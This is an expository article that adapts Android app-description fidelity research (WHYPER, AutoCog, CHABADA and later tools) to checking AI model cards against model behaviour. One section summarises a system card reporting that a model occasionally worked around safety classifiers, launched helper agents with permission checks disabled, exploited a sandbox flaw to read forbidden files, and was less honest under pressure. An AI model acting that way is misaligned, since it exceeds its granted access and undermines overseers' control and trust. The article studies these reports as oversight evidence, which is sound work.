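# Checking AI model cards against model behaviour with methods from Android app research

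## App permissions, store descriptions and model cards

Description-to-behaviour fidelity is the extent to which a program's published description matches what the program requests and does. The term comes from security research on Android. Since 2013, researchers have built tools that compare an app's store description with the access the app requests or the code it runs. AI developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, stating what the model is for, how they tested it and how it scored. For most readers, this document is the main evidence about a product they cannot inspect. The Android research offers at least the outline of a method for checking such documents.

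### Permissions, manifests and sensitive APIs

*Android Security Using NLP Techniques* (Sen and Can, 2021), a review of research that applies natural-language processing (the analysis of human language by computer) to app security, describes how Android limits what apps can do. Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in a sandbox, a space sealed off from other apps and from most of the device. Inside the sandbox, an app can compute, draw on the screen and keep its own files. To open the user's address book or switch on the microphone, it has to call an operating system function. These functions make up an application programming interface, or API. A sensitive API is a system function that an app can call only if it holds a certain permission.

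The developer declares each permission in the manifest, a file that travels inside the app's package. For an app that reads contacts, the programming guide from CodePath gives this line:

`<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_CONTACTS" />`

When the app later calls the function that returns the address book, Android checks whether the app holds READ_CONTACTS, and the call fails if it doesn't. The app's code can't get around this check unless Android itself has a flaw.

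Who grants an Android permission depends on what an app could do with it. According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, Google's guide for programmers, the system grants "normal" permissions automatically at installation because they pose little risk to the user. It grants "signature" permissions only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defines the permission. "Dangerous" or runtime permissions cover access to location, contacts, camera and microphone, among other things, and the system prompts the user to allow or deny them. A few especially powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps, need special permissions that the user turns on in the system settings. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*, the prompts are meant to keep apps from accessing private data without the user's consent.

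The first fidelity research predates Android's runtime permission prompts. Before Android 6.0, users had to accept all of an app's dangerous permissions when they installed it and could not withdraw any of them later, so the store page was almost the only place where they could make a decision. WHYPER (2013) and CHABADA (2014) both date from that period. WHYPER looks in an app's description for sentences that explain each requested permission, and CHABADA looks for apps that behave differently from others with similar descriptions.

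The manifest limits what an app can access, and a checker can read that limit without running the app. But Android Developers describe the declarations as showing which permissions an app "might request", and an app may never use a permission it declares. A permission also doesn't specify the purpose of the access. READ_CONTACTS covers both an app that finds the user's friends and one that copies the address book to a stranger's server. Sometimes the developer has barely thought about the access, because an app that includes a ready-made software library inherits the permissions the library needs, as Android Developers warn.

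### What the description is for

The store description, where a developer tells prospective users what the app does, fills part of that gap. It is partly advertising. It is also short, so some researchers turned to user reviews and to privacy policies, in which developers set out how they handle personal data.

Sen and Can give an example that explains why researchers study app descriptions. An anti-virus program may need a long list of dangerous permissions, but the same list would be odd for a daily horoscope app. The horoscope app's developer ought to explain the permissions in the description, though a malicious developer has every reason to leave them out. While users could notice the omission, most pay little attention to permission requests, so the researchers set out to automate the comparison of descriptions with permissions.

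Android researchers asked whether an app does what its description leads a user to expect. Much of the work covers a narrower question, whether the description accounts for the dangerous permissions the app requests. Sen and Can call this description-to-permission fidelity. A tool can check it using only the store page and the manifest. To learn what the app does with its access, someone has to analyse the code or watch the app run.

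A description may leave out something the app does, such as the horoscope app reading the call log, which is called undeclared behaviour. It may also advertise something the app doesn't do, such as scanning for viruses, which is an overclaim. The Android researchers cared mostly about undeclared behaviour, because spying shows up there. They treated a gap in the text only as grounds for suspicion, because a careless developer can leave the same gap as a dishonest one. Sen and Can therefore suggest passing suspicious apps on to slower and more resource-intensive kinds of analysis.

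### Precision, recall and false alarms

Any tool that flags mismatches between apps and their descriptions will flag some wrongly and miss some real ones. Suppose a tool examines 200 apps, and people who study the same apps carefully find 20 that do something their descriptions omit. If the tool flags 24 apps, including 16 of those 20, it has missed 4 real mismatches and raised 8 false alarms.

Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, here 16 out of 24 (67%). Recall is the share of real cases that the tool reports, here 16 out of 20 (80%).

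Accuracy would be a poor substitute for precision and recall. The tool classified 188 of the 200 apps correctly, or 94%, but a tool that never reported anything would score 90%. Precision, however, depends on how common the real cases are. Suppose the same tool, which has 80% recall and wrongly flags 8 in every 180 good apps, checks 200 apps of which only two are bad. On average it will report 1.6 real cases and 8.8 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 15%. Precision measured on a test collection with many bad apps can therefore greatly overstate the precision a tool would have where bad apps are rare. Recall is hard to establish because somebody has to inspect the apps that the tool did not flag.

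### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted in 2018 and published in 2019. They had fairly small systems in mind, such as a program that detects smiles in photographs, and they wanted developers to report how well a model worked for different groups of people instead of a single average. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a model card as a short, readable document that explains what a model is for and how to use it responsibly.

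A short document about the model alone omits much of what a user encounters. A chatbot combines a model with instructions, filters, connections to other software and some monitoring. A system card is a similar but longer document that covers a deployed AI system, including its safeguards and safety tests. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone.

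The terms "model card" and "system card" overlap in practice. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of "model card" to "system card" on one page, but an entry four days later uses "model card" for the previous model's document. Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes. No common format exists, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that this makes products hard to compare. They also report that more than half of the repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, have incomplete documentation.

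### A system card of late 2026

Some model cards have become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) released in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is available to general users and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic notes in each part of the card which configuration it tested. Readers need to keep track of this because a result for one configuration may not hold for the other.

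The account of the training data takes up about a page. It names broad sources (public web pages, public and private datasets, text from other models) and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and gives little that an outsider could verify. Nearly everything else concerns tests:

- **Catastrophic risk.** Anthropic measures the model against thresholds in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require.
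- **Cybersecurity.** These pages hold scores on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, and an account of how well the safeguards stood up to attack.
- **Harmful requests and agents.** Anthropic reports how often the model complies with dangerous requests, and how it behaves as an agent, that is, when it carries out a task through software tools over many steps.
- **Alignment.** At nearly 50 pages this is the longest part. It deals with deception, misuse and attempts to get around restrictions.
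- **Model welfare.** Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and preferences.
- **Capabilities.** Some 40 pages of benchmark results run from programming and law to organic chemistry.

The card contains very different kinds of statements. Some are scores, and others are frequencies. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Some statements report that a behaviour was not found, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which monitoring did not detect. Others are judgements, such as the rating of catastrophic alignment risk as "low", up from "very low". Many are unflattering. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that during outside testing it exploited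 a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, which makes them first-party results. System cards also include third-party results, which come from anyone other than the developer, but these are not always fully independent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, contributed a summary to the card for the successor model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR drafted the text, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR relied on access to the model and on some information that Anthropic supplied. Its observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early".

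That successor came out on November 9, and its card keeps much the same structure, judging by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Other developers organize their cards differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 27 pages on monitorability (how well overseers can detect what a model is doing) and roughly one on hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, is also a set of linked web pages with a change log.

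Change logs are worth checking because a model card can change after publication. Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models", which narrowed it considerably, to match the wording it had used before. Anyone who checks a card therefore has to record which version they read.

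### The correspondence

To compare a model card with a model's behaviour as Android researchers compared descriptions with apps, an evaluator needs a counterpart for each thing they used. The behaviour specification, a document in which a developer sets out how it wants its models to act, is a candidate counterpart to the privacy policy. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and the Mythos 5.1 card describes it as the target of the later stages of training. The candidate counterpart to the permission list is the set of tools and access that someone gives a model. Claude outputs only text, but that text can trigger actions when a company connects Claude to a file system, a web browser or an email account.

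The remaining pairs concern the program itself. The bytecode in an Android package, compiled instructions that an analyst can examine without running them, corresponds to a model's weights. An execution trace, which records the calls an app makes as it runs, corresponds to a transcript of the prompts, replies and any tool use when a model is tested.

| Role in the comparison | Android app | AI model |
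|---|---|---|
| The developer's public account of the product | Store description | Model card or system card |
| The developer's stated rules | Privacy policy | Behaviour specification |
| What the program can reach | Permission list in the manifest | Tools and access given to the model |
| What the program consists of | Bytecode | Weights |
| What the program did on one occasion | Execution trace | Evaluation transcript |

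## How WHYPER and its successors check each requested permission

WHYPER searches an app's store description for sentences that explain why the app needs each permission it requests. Pandita, Xiao and colleagues believed it was the first attempt to automate this search (*WHYPER*, 2013). If WHYPER finds no such sentence for a permission, an app store could warn the user or ask the developer for an explanation.

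WHYPER uses grammatical analysis to rule out irrelevant uses of a word, such as "contact me at" followed by an email address, which has nothing to do with the address book. It uses a small map of what each permission covers to find descriptions of features that draw on the address book but never use the word "contact". A keyword search would be much simpler to build, but it would wrongly match the first kind of text and miss the second.

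### From a yoga exercise to the address book

One description contains the sentence "Also you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". The sentence doesn't mention contacts, but a reader might infer that the app needs the address book to find those friends. Pandita and colleagues treat the sentence as an indirect reference to READ_CONTACTS.

WHYPER first splits the description into sentences. This is awkward because developers fill store descriptions with bullet points, stars, abbreviations and trailing dots. WHYPER keeps a list of abbreviations so that it doesn't end a sentence at "e.g.", treats bullets as sentence breaks, and cuts long lists into separate items. It also joins names such as "Google Maps" into single units, which later steps leave unchanged.

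Next, the Stanford Parser, a program that analyses grammar, marks each word's part of speech and how it relates to the other words. In the yoga sentence, "you" is the subject of "share" and "exercise" is its object, while "your" shows whose friends they are.

WHYPER uses these relations to build a tree in first-order logic, a notation that separates things from the actions and relations that involve them. Things such as "email" are the tree's leaves, and actions such as "share" are the nodes where it branches. WHYPER can therefore distinguish the two meanings of "contact", which is a leaf in "displays user contacts" and a branching node in "contact me".

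A semantic graph lists the resource that a permission protects, the subordinate resources within it, and the actions an app can perform on each. Pandita and colleagues built these graphs from Android's API documentation. For example, the class for the address book has a member called "email", so email is a subordinate resource of contacts, as are number, location, birthday and anniversary. They took the actions, such as insert, update and delete, from the function names. They followed a fixed procedure that they thought a program could carry out, but they had not automated it.

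WHYPER then compares the tree with the graph:

1. It looks for a tip of the tree that names the main resource or a synonym. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The yoga sentence has no tip that means "contacts".
2. It tries the subordinate resources instead and finds "email".
3. It climbs from "email" towards the top of the tree and compares each action on the way with the actions listed for email. It reaches "share".
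4. The graph lists "send" for email. WordNet rates "share" and "send" as similar enough, so WHYPER marks the sentence as one that explains READ_CONTACTS.

The search goes only one level down from the main resource, because a deeper search would produce more accidental matches.

A match means that the sentence describes something an app might do with contacts, but the app may not need the permission to do it. Pandita and colleagues point out that an app can open the phone's own address book and let the user pick a person, which requires no permission. Sentences about sharing with friends have continued to cause problems. In *Attention* (2021), Alecakir, Can and Sen examined AC-Net, a later collection of hand-labelled descriptions. Its annotators decided that sharing a photo with friends on Facebook and Twitter required the contacts permission, but that sharing workouts with friends on social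 media did not. Any score for a tool like WHYPER depends on such judgements.

### What the test measured

Pandita and colleagues began with 16,001 apps, the 500 most popular free ones in each category of Google's store in January 2012. Of these, 2,327 requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. The researchers drew 200 at random for each permission and dropped those without an English description, which left 581 apps and 9,953 sentences. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences by hand, and at least two read each sentence. They marked 763, about one in thirteen, as showing a need for the permission.

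| Permission | Sentences marked by hand | Flagged by WHYPER | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 235 | 204 | 186 | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| Calendar | 283 | 288 | 241 | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Microphone | 245 | 259 | 195 | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| All three | 763 | 751 | 622 | 82.8% | 81.5% |

The bottom row shows that WHYPER flagged 751 sentences overall and was right about 622, for a precision of 82.8% (622/751) and a recall of 81.5% (622/763). The paper labels these figures column averages, though they come from the pooled counts. Its results summary gives 80.1% and 78.6% instead, without explanation, and it prints 75.9% for the microphone, where the figure calculated from the counts is 75.3%. The discrepancies are small, and the higher pair of overall figures matches the counts.

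WHYPER's precision is the share of the sentences it flags that actually explain a permission. When WHYPER wrongly flags a sentence, it may hide a missing explanation. When it overlooks a sentence that does explain a permission, it may raise a false alarm, but only if no other sentence in the description explains the same permission. Pandita and colleagues considered wrongly flagged sentences worse because they reassure users without reason. Of the 581 descriptions, 109 contained at least one wrongly flagged sentence and 86 contained at least one that WHYPER had overlooked.

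WHYPER's analysis of grammar produced far fewer false positives than keyword search, with little effect on recall. For contacts, the researchers searched for "contact", "data", "number", "name" and "email". This search wrongly flagged 265 sentences, including one that praised an app for helping children with "learning numbers", while WHYPER wrongly flagged 18. Judging from the published figures, the keywords found about 183 of the 235 contacts sentences, and WHYPER found 186. Across the three permissions, WHYPER's precision was on average 41.6 percentage points higher than keyword search's, and its recall was 1.2 points lower.

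The keyword list was not a strong baseline, however, because words such as "data" and "name" appear in many kinds of sentences. According to Sen and Can, a 2015 tool called ACODE combined statistically chosen keywords with an analysis of the app's code and got results comparable to WHYPER's. Some of WHYPER's advantage over the keyword list may therefore come from poorly chosen keywords.

### Recordings, ringtones and a candle

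One wrongly flagged sentence was "You can now turn recordings into ringtones." The recordings already exist, so this feature doesn't need the microphone. WHYPER correctly identified "recordings" as something the microphone permission covers. It then matched "turn" to "start", an action in its graph, because its WordNet-based measure rated the two verbs 93.3% similar. Most of the wrongly flagged sentences had a verb mismatched in this way.

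WHYPER missed the sentence "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle". It matched "mic" to the microphone, but no API document describes blowing into a microphone as a way of recording sound. Pandita and colleagues tried adding two pairs to the graph by hand, "blow into" with "microphone" and "record" with "call". Recall for the microphone rose from 6.6 points below keyword search to 0.6 points above it, with no loss of precision. They left this improvement out of their main results, and it would have been weak evidence anyway, because they chose the pairs after reading the errors the pairs were meant to fix.

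Bad writing caused many of the remaining errors. The parser made mistakes on long sentences with little punctuation, including an ungrammatical one about a pregnancy calendar, and WHYPER could not recover from a wrong parse.

### What WHYPER leaves unchecked

WHYPER never inspects the app's code and can't determine whether the description is true. Pandita and colleagues write that it "does not attempt to detect such lies".

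A dishonest developer can easily get past this check. Someone who wants to eavesdrop can publish a voice notes app, describe that feature accurately, and also record at other times. The description would still explain the microphone permission. To catch outright lies, Pandita and colleagues rely on human readers, who they assume will notice that a sentence about an unexpected function is out of place. They add that a false claim gives the store grounds to remove the app and might even lead to prosecution. The grammatical analysis offers some protection against developers who paste keywords into the description to improve their search ranking.

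The method also works better for some permissions than others. Ordinary users know what an address book, a calendar and a microphone are, so developers have a reason to mention them. Nearly every app uses the internet, and Pandita and colleagues didn't expect a semantic graph for internet access to be much use. They expected location and phone identifiers to trigger alarms for many apps, because earlier research had found that apps often passed this information on without the user's knowledge. Although most of these alarms would be correct, they advised app stores to start with other permissions and see how developers reacted.

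### AutoCog learns from other apps

AutoCog, which Zhengyang Qu and colleagues published in 2014, uses the descriptions and permission requests of 37,845 apps, rather than the API documents, to learn which phrases go with which permissions.

The central calculation asks how much more common a permission is among apps that use a certain phrase than among apps in general:

(share of apps with the phrase that request the permission − share of all apps that request it) ÷ share of all apps that request it

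About 13.7% of the apps requested READ_CONTACTS. If the share were 41.1% among apps whose descriptions mention an "address book", the phrase would score 2, meaning 200% above the ordinary rate. A word such as "game" is common everywhere, so it would score close to zero. AutoCog also calculates how much more common the phrase is among apps that request the permission, and combines the two results. It gives partial credit for related phrases, which it recognises by comparing how strongly each is associated with the same Wikipedia articles.

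AutoCog keeps the 500 best phrases for each permission. A phrase alone can mislead, as "map" does in a sentence that mentions Google Maps only as an example of another app. AutoCog therefore pairs each phrase with a word it depends on grammatically. It keeps a pair only if a large majority of the apps that use it request the permission, with a threshold of 80% to 95% depending on the permission. The camera pairs include "snap" with "photo" and "deposit" with "check". The microphone pairs include "blow" with "microphone", which WHYPER's graph lacked.

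Qu and colleagues scored whole descriptions instead of single sentences. Across eleven permissions, AutoCog recognised descriptions that explain a permission with 92.6% precision and 92.0% recall. WHYPER produced results for ten of the eleven, with 85.5% precision and 66.5% recall. WHYPER did about as well as before on its original three permissions but badly on several new ones. For access to external storage, it recognised only 11 of the 58 descriptions that human readers thought adequate. The API documents for that permission cover managing downloads but not saving a photo or transferring a file.

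These counts also let us calculate how often a warning would have been right, which matters more to anyone looking for mismatches. A right warning means only that the description doesn't explain the permission. For contacts, human readers found no explanation in 82 of 190 descriptions. WHYPER would have issued 92 warnings, 73 of them right (79%), and AutoCog would have issued 86, 77 of them right (90%).

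The eleven permissions exclude three that developers hardly ever explain, so the averages leave out some of the hardest cases. Pandita and colleagues had expected good results for one of the three, access to the call log, but human readers found it explained in 6% of descriptions. Another lets an app see which other apps are running. Readers found a reason for it in 2% of descriptions, while AutoCog found one in 18%. AutoCog's developers suggest that it may detect implicit reasons that people miss. They also acknowledge that if many antivirus apps request a permission, AutoCog comes to associate the word "antivirus" with that permission even where there is no direct connection. Sen and Can likewise warn that AutoCog can find relationships that don't exist. It can therefore treat a permission as explained when the permission is merely common among similar apps. CHABADA, the other early tool,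 explicitly compares each app with similar ones.

### Neural networks and the labels they learn from

Later researchers replaced lists of phrases with neural networks, which process a sentence as a sequence of words and learn from examples which sequences matter. These networks can distinguish between different uses of the word "contact". For example, Alecakir and colleagues' network gave a score of 0.99 to a sentence about merging duplicate contacts and 0.004 to one that invited readers to "contact us" with questions.

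Its overall results were less impressive. Alecakir and colleagues tested it on 2,472 sentences from the AC-Net collection, of which annotators had marked 87 as explaining the contacts permission. The network found 68 of them and wrongly flagged 53 others, for a recall of 78% and a precision of 56%. WHYPER's precision for contacts was 91%, but the two figures aren't fairly comparable, because explanatory sentences were about half as common in this test as in WHYPER's, and rarer cases lower precision. The labels were also unreliable. The researchers reviewed the 19 sentences that the network had missed and attributed 12 of the misses to annotators' mistakes. For example, annotators had marked a sentence about buying furniture with Android Pay as explaining access to contacts.

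In *Understanding Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions Using Deep Learning*, Feichtner and Gruber (2020) trained a network on about 77,000 descriptions, without any hand labels, to predict which groups of permissions each app requested. The network detects patterns of one to three words anywhere in a description and gives each of nine permission groups a score. If an app requests a permission from a group with a low score, the description probably doesn't account for it.

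The abstract reports a precision between 71% and 93% for individual permission groups, based on a test on 1,000 descriptions. That range leaves out the two weakest groups, the call log and the calendar. Precision was 70% for the call log and 55% for the calendar, and recall for the calendar was only 24%. Averaged over all nine groups, precision was 77% and recall was 56%.

These percentages measure how well the network predicts an app's permissions from its text, not how many of its warnings are right. The network recognised 56% of the requests for location, so the other 44% would each have produced a warning. Some of those descriptions may have explained the request in words the network hadn't learned, and someone would have to read them to find out. In their conclusion, Feichtner and Gruber nevertheless present the 71% to 93% as the precision with which they uncovered discrepancies.

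Feichtner and Gruber examine three apps closely. AndroMedia, a video editor, requested access to the phone, the microphone and the user's location, and its description explained none of them. The network gave these requests scores of 27%, 17% and 1%. Feichtner and Gruber see no practical reason for a video editor to have any of the three, although a microphone would be useful for recording a commentary. For Lieferheld, a German food-delivery app, the network gave storage access a score of 71%, even though the description didn't hint at it. The description did mention scanning vouchers with the camera, and apps that request the camera often request storage too. As with AutoCog, the score reflected which permissions other developers request, not an explanation in the app's own description.

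### How many alerts survive a closer look

A description may leave a permission unexplained because the privacy policy covers it or because the app never uses it. *Revisiting the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android applications* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2016) examines how many alerts have such causes. Its tool, TAPVerifier, checks AutoCog's alerts against the app's privacy policy, the policies of the software libraries it includes, and its bytecode.

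TAPVerifier searches the policies for nine sentence patterns built around 109 verbs such as "collect", "store" and "share". Three people other than the paper's authors checked the tool's results for 100 policies. It had identified 4,576 sentences as describing data collection, of which 82 were wrong, and had missed 104 others. Its precision was therefore 98.2% and its recall 97.7%, much higher than anyone had achieved with store descriptions, perhaps because policies written by lawyers or from templates are worded more uniformly than advertising.

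TAPVerifier searches the app's code for calls to sensitive APIs and for requests to the databases where Android keeps contacts and calendar entries. If it finds neither for a permission, it treats that permission as unused and drops the alert.

Yu and colleagues ran the tool on 1,197 apps. For some of the permissions, the table shows how many alerts each check removed. A dash means they reported no result for library policies.

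| Permission | AutoCog alerts | Covered by the app's policy | Covered by a library's policy | Never used in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on the phone | 463 | 29 | – | 234 |
| Precise location | 203 | 40 | 133 | 39 |
| Contacts (reading) | 98 | 26 | 54 | 16 |
| Camera | 201 | 30 | – | 82 |
| Microphone | 89 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| External storage | 582 | 109 | 39 | 64 |

Half of the alerts about account access concerned a permission that the code never used. Library policies covered about two-thirds of the alerts about precise location. The three numbers for precise location add up to more than 203, so some alerts fall under more than one heading.

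Some of the reductions are more trustworthy than others. Those based on the app's own policy are the most straightforward, and Yu and colleagues checked the matches. For contacts, TAPVerifier had matched 31 alerts to a policy, and 26 of the matches were correct. The tool also wrongly matched "credit card number" to the SD card, and so counted storage access as explained by the policy. It does not distinguish reading from writing, so a policy that discloses reading contacts will suppress an alert about changing them.

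The library policies are much weaker evidence. TAPVerifier drops an alert if the app contains a library whose policy mentions the data, without checking that this library uses the permission. It dropped 54 contacts alerts on this basis, yet Yu and colleagues' code analysis found no library using the contacts permission in any of the apps with contacts alerts. For precise location, TAPVerifier dropped 133 alerts because of library policies, but the code analysis found libraries using the permission in only 77 of the apps. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and say an alert should stay if one library's policy mentions the data but a different library uses it.

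The finding about unused permissions depends on how well a program can read an app's code without running it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue in *APIMind* that such analysis fails when developers scramble the code, load parts of it only while the app runs, or call functions indirectly. They assess fidelity at run time instead. TAPVerifier may therefore have missed uses of some of the 234 account permissions.

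An alert about an unused permission is a false alarm if the check is meant to find things the app does that its description omits, because the app does nothing with the permission. The alert is correct if the check is meant to find requested permissions that the description does not account for. The user has still granted access for no stated reason, and a later version of the app could start to use it.

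The sample also favoured TAPVerifier because all 1,197 apps had a privacy policy in English. Sen and Can cite a 2019 analysis in which only 50.5% of apps linked to a policy from their store page, and the method has no policy to check for the rest. Policies can also be inaccurate. PPChecker, another tool that Sen and Can describe, looks for policies that omit or contradict what the app does.

### Language models and privacy labels

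A language model can compare two texts without a semantic graph or a list of learned phrases. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) used Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to compare the public descriptions of customised chatbots with the instructions their developers wrote. The model returns a score from 0, for completely different tasks, to 1, for instructions that precisely extend the description. It also gives a reason, which helps a person review the result. The method is easy to set up, but it doesn't observe the chatbot in use.

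*PrivacyAssist* (2026) uses a language-model agent to check Android's privacy labels. In the Data Safety section of an app's Google Play page, the developer declares which types of data the app collects or shares. The agent compares this declaration with the permissions in the manifest, warns the user about inconsistencies and explains them in ordinary language. But the developer writes both the label and the manifest, so a developer who is careless or dishonest in both can pass. An inconsistency also doesn't prove wrongdoing. If an app uses the phone's location without sending it anywhere, a label that doesn't list location as collected could be correct.

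Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, go further and observe the app while it runs. They examine permission explanations, the short messages that developers can show just before or beside Android's own permission prompt. Google recommends these messages but leaves their content to developers. SCOPE uses four language-model agents. One reads the explanation from a screenshot, another judges its wording, a third infers the permission's purpose from the app's API calls, and the last writes a report with suggested improvements. Wang and colleagues report 98% accuracy for reading the explanations, 92% accuracy for inferring the purpose and 93.5% consistency for judging the wording.

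Before building the tool, the researchers studied 600 apps from the Chinese market by hand. They used each app for at least five minutes while a monitoring program recorded its calls to sensitive APIs. The apps made 1,031 permission requests, of which 158 came with no explanation. Of the 873 explanations given, 70 had faulty wording. Most of these were vague, such as "to provide better services", and 18 put unjustified pressure on the user. The researchers found 246 explanations (28%) incomplete, mainly because the developers hadn't mentioned third-party libraries that also used the data. The real number of incomplete explanations is probably higher, because five minutes of use won't trigger everything an app can do.

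A navigation app in the study told users it needed their location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles. The monitoring program recorded a ByteDance advertising library also reading the location in the background. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to disclose, because the explanation would not lead a user to expect it. TAPVerifier could have dismissed the same case as a false alarm if the library's own privacy policy mentioned location, even for a user who had never heard of the library.

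## How CHABADA finds apps that behave unlike others with similar descriptions

CHABADA groups apps by their store descriptions, then looks in each group for apps whose code differs from the rest. For example, it flags a weather app that can send text messages because other weather apps can't. In *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) assume that most users would consider the usual behaviour of apps in a well-run store legitimate. Unlike WHYPER, CHABADA doesn't look for sentences that explain a permission. It needs no labelled sentences or examples of malicious apps, because it learns what is normal from the apps in the store.

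### London Restaurants in five steps

London Restaurants Bars & Pubs + was a free guide to places to eat and drink. Its description listed search by type of food, a map and directions, but didn't mention advertising.

To collect apps for CHABADA, the researchers ran a script in the winter and spring of 2013 that repeatedly downloaded the top 150 free apps in each of Google Play's 30 categories, 32,136 apps in all. They deleted non-English text from the descriptions, removed common words such as "the", and cut the remaining words to their stems, so that "playing" and "player" both became "plai". They then dropped apps whose descriptions had fewer than ten words left and apps that used no sensitive APIs. This left 22,521 apps, including London Restaurants, whose description now began "look restaur bar pub".

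The second step finds the topics of the descriptions. Gorla and colleagues used Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. LDA treats each description as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. Without a predefined list of topics, it searches for those that best account for the whole collection. It might put "map", "traffic" and "route" in one topic and "city", "tour" and "visit" in another. The researchers set the number of topics to 30, the number of store categories, and named each topic based on its most typical words. LDA described London Restaurants as 59.8% "navigation and travel", 19.9% "food and recipes" and 14.0% "travel".

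Next, CHABADA uses K-means to group apps with similar mixtures of topics into clusters. K-means places a chosen number of centre points among the apps, assigns each app to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its apps, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Suppose one app is 60% topic 1 and 40% topic 2, and another is 50% topic 1, 30% topic 2 and 20% topic 4. The distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.24. An app that is 40% topic 3 and 60% topic 4 is 1.02 away from the first, so it would probably join another cluster. The researchers tried different numbers of clusters, up to 120, and kept the set of 32 because its apps fitted their own cluster best compared with the neighbouring ones. London Restaurants joined 1,272 other apps in the "navigation and travel" cluster.

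In the fourth step, CHABADA lists the sensitive APIs that each app's code calls, counting a call only if the manifest also requests the matching permission. Gorla and colleagues preferred API calls to permissions because calls reveal more about what an app does, and because almost 30% of apps request permissions they never use. London Restaurants used 18 sensitive APIs. Most dealt with the internet connection or the phone's location, as one would expect from a map. Three others retrieved the user's accounts, device identifier and phone number.

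In the last step, CHABADA uses a one-class support vector machine to find the outliers in each cluster. It represents each app as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each sensitive API, which places apps with similar calls close together in a many-dimensional space. The support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the apps it learns from. Any app outside the boundary is an outlier, and apps further outside rank higher. Unlike most classifiers, this one learns from ordinary apps alone and needs no examples of bad ones.

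The London Restaurants app fell outside the boundary because few navigation apps made the three calls that retrieve accounts, the device identifier and the phone number. The researchers found that the app secretly sent this information, along with the user's location, to an advertising service.

Gorla and colleagues say that if the app's description had openly disclosed this behaviour, the app would have been in the "advertisements" cluster, where it would no longer have been an outlier. That seems optimistic, because the descriptions in that cluster were on average 97% about policies and advertising, and one sentence of disclosure would hardly have moved a restaurant guide there. CHABADA would probably have flagged the app even if its description had explained the behaviour.

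### What a check of 160 outliers found

To find out whether the outliers deserved attention, the researchers took the five highest-ranked apps from each of the 32 clusters. One researcher read each app's description and API list and inspected its code, spending about two minutes on a benign app and up to five on a suspicious one. An app counted as malicious if it did something sensitive that its description didn't mention and that harmed the user's interests. It counted as dubious if the behaviour was undeclared but not necessarily harmful.

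The reviewer judged 42 of the 160 apps malicious (26%), 20 dubious (13%) and 98 benign (61%). Many of the malicious apps, including one called "Mosquito Repellent – No Ads", contained advertising libraries that collected phone numbers, locations and email addresses. The dubious apps included a version of the card game UNO that read the user's location, and a Yahoo email app that could send text messages. Neither app's description explained this behaviour.

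All five outliers in the advertisements cluster were malicious, while all five were benign in six other clusters, including music and language. The navigation cluster had four benign outliers and one dubious one, so London Restaurants was either the dubious one or ranked below the top five. The mosquito apps collected much the same data as London Restaurants but counted as malicious, so dubious and malicious apps may have been hard to tell apart.

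The reviewer was a co-author of the paper, and Gorla and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. They published their data so that others could recheck it, and the whole dataset is available on Saarland University's *About CHABADA* page. Nobody inspected a random sample of apps in the same way, and advertising libraries were common in free apps, so some of the 26% might have turned up without any ranking. Checking the top outliers also can't show how many bad apps CHABADA missed.

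### When bad behaviour is normal

CHABADA flagged two card games, Mr. Will's Stud Poker and Mr. Will's Draw Poker, because they did not collect sensitive data. Both games belonged to the "money" cluster, where several apps contained advertising libraries that collected such data.

CHABADA's main weakness is that it detects uncommon behaviour, and common behaviour can also be unacceptable. An app that reads the user's phone number stands out if it is the only one in fifty to do so, but if forty do it, the ten that don't start to look odd. An undisclosed practice therefore becomes harder to detect as more developers adopt it. Free apps make this worse because so many of them depend on advertising. Gorla and colleagues recognise this bias and expect adding paid apps to improve their results.

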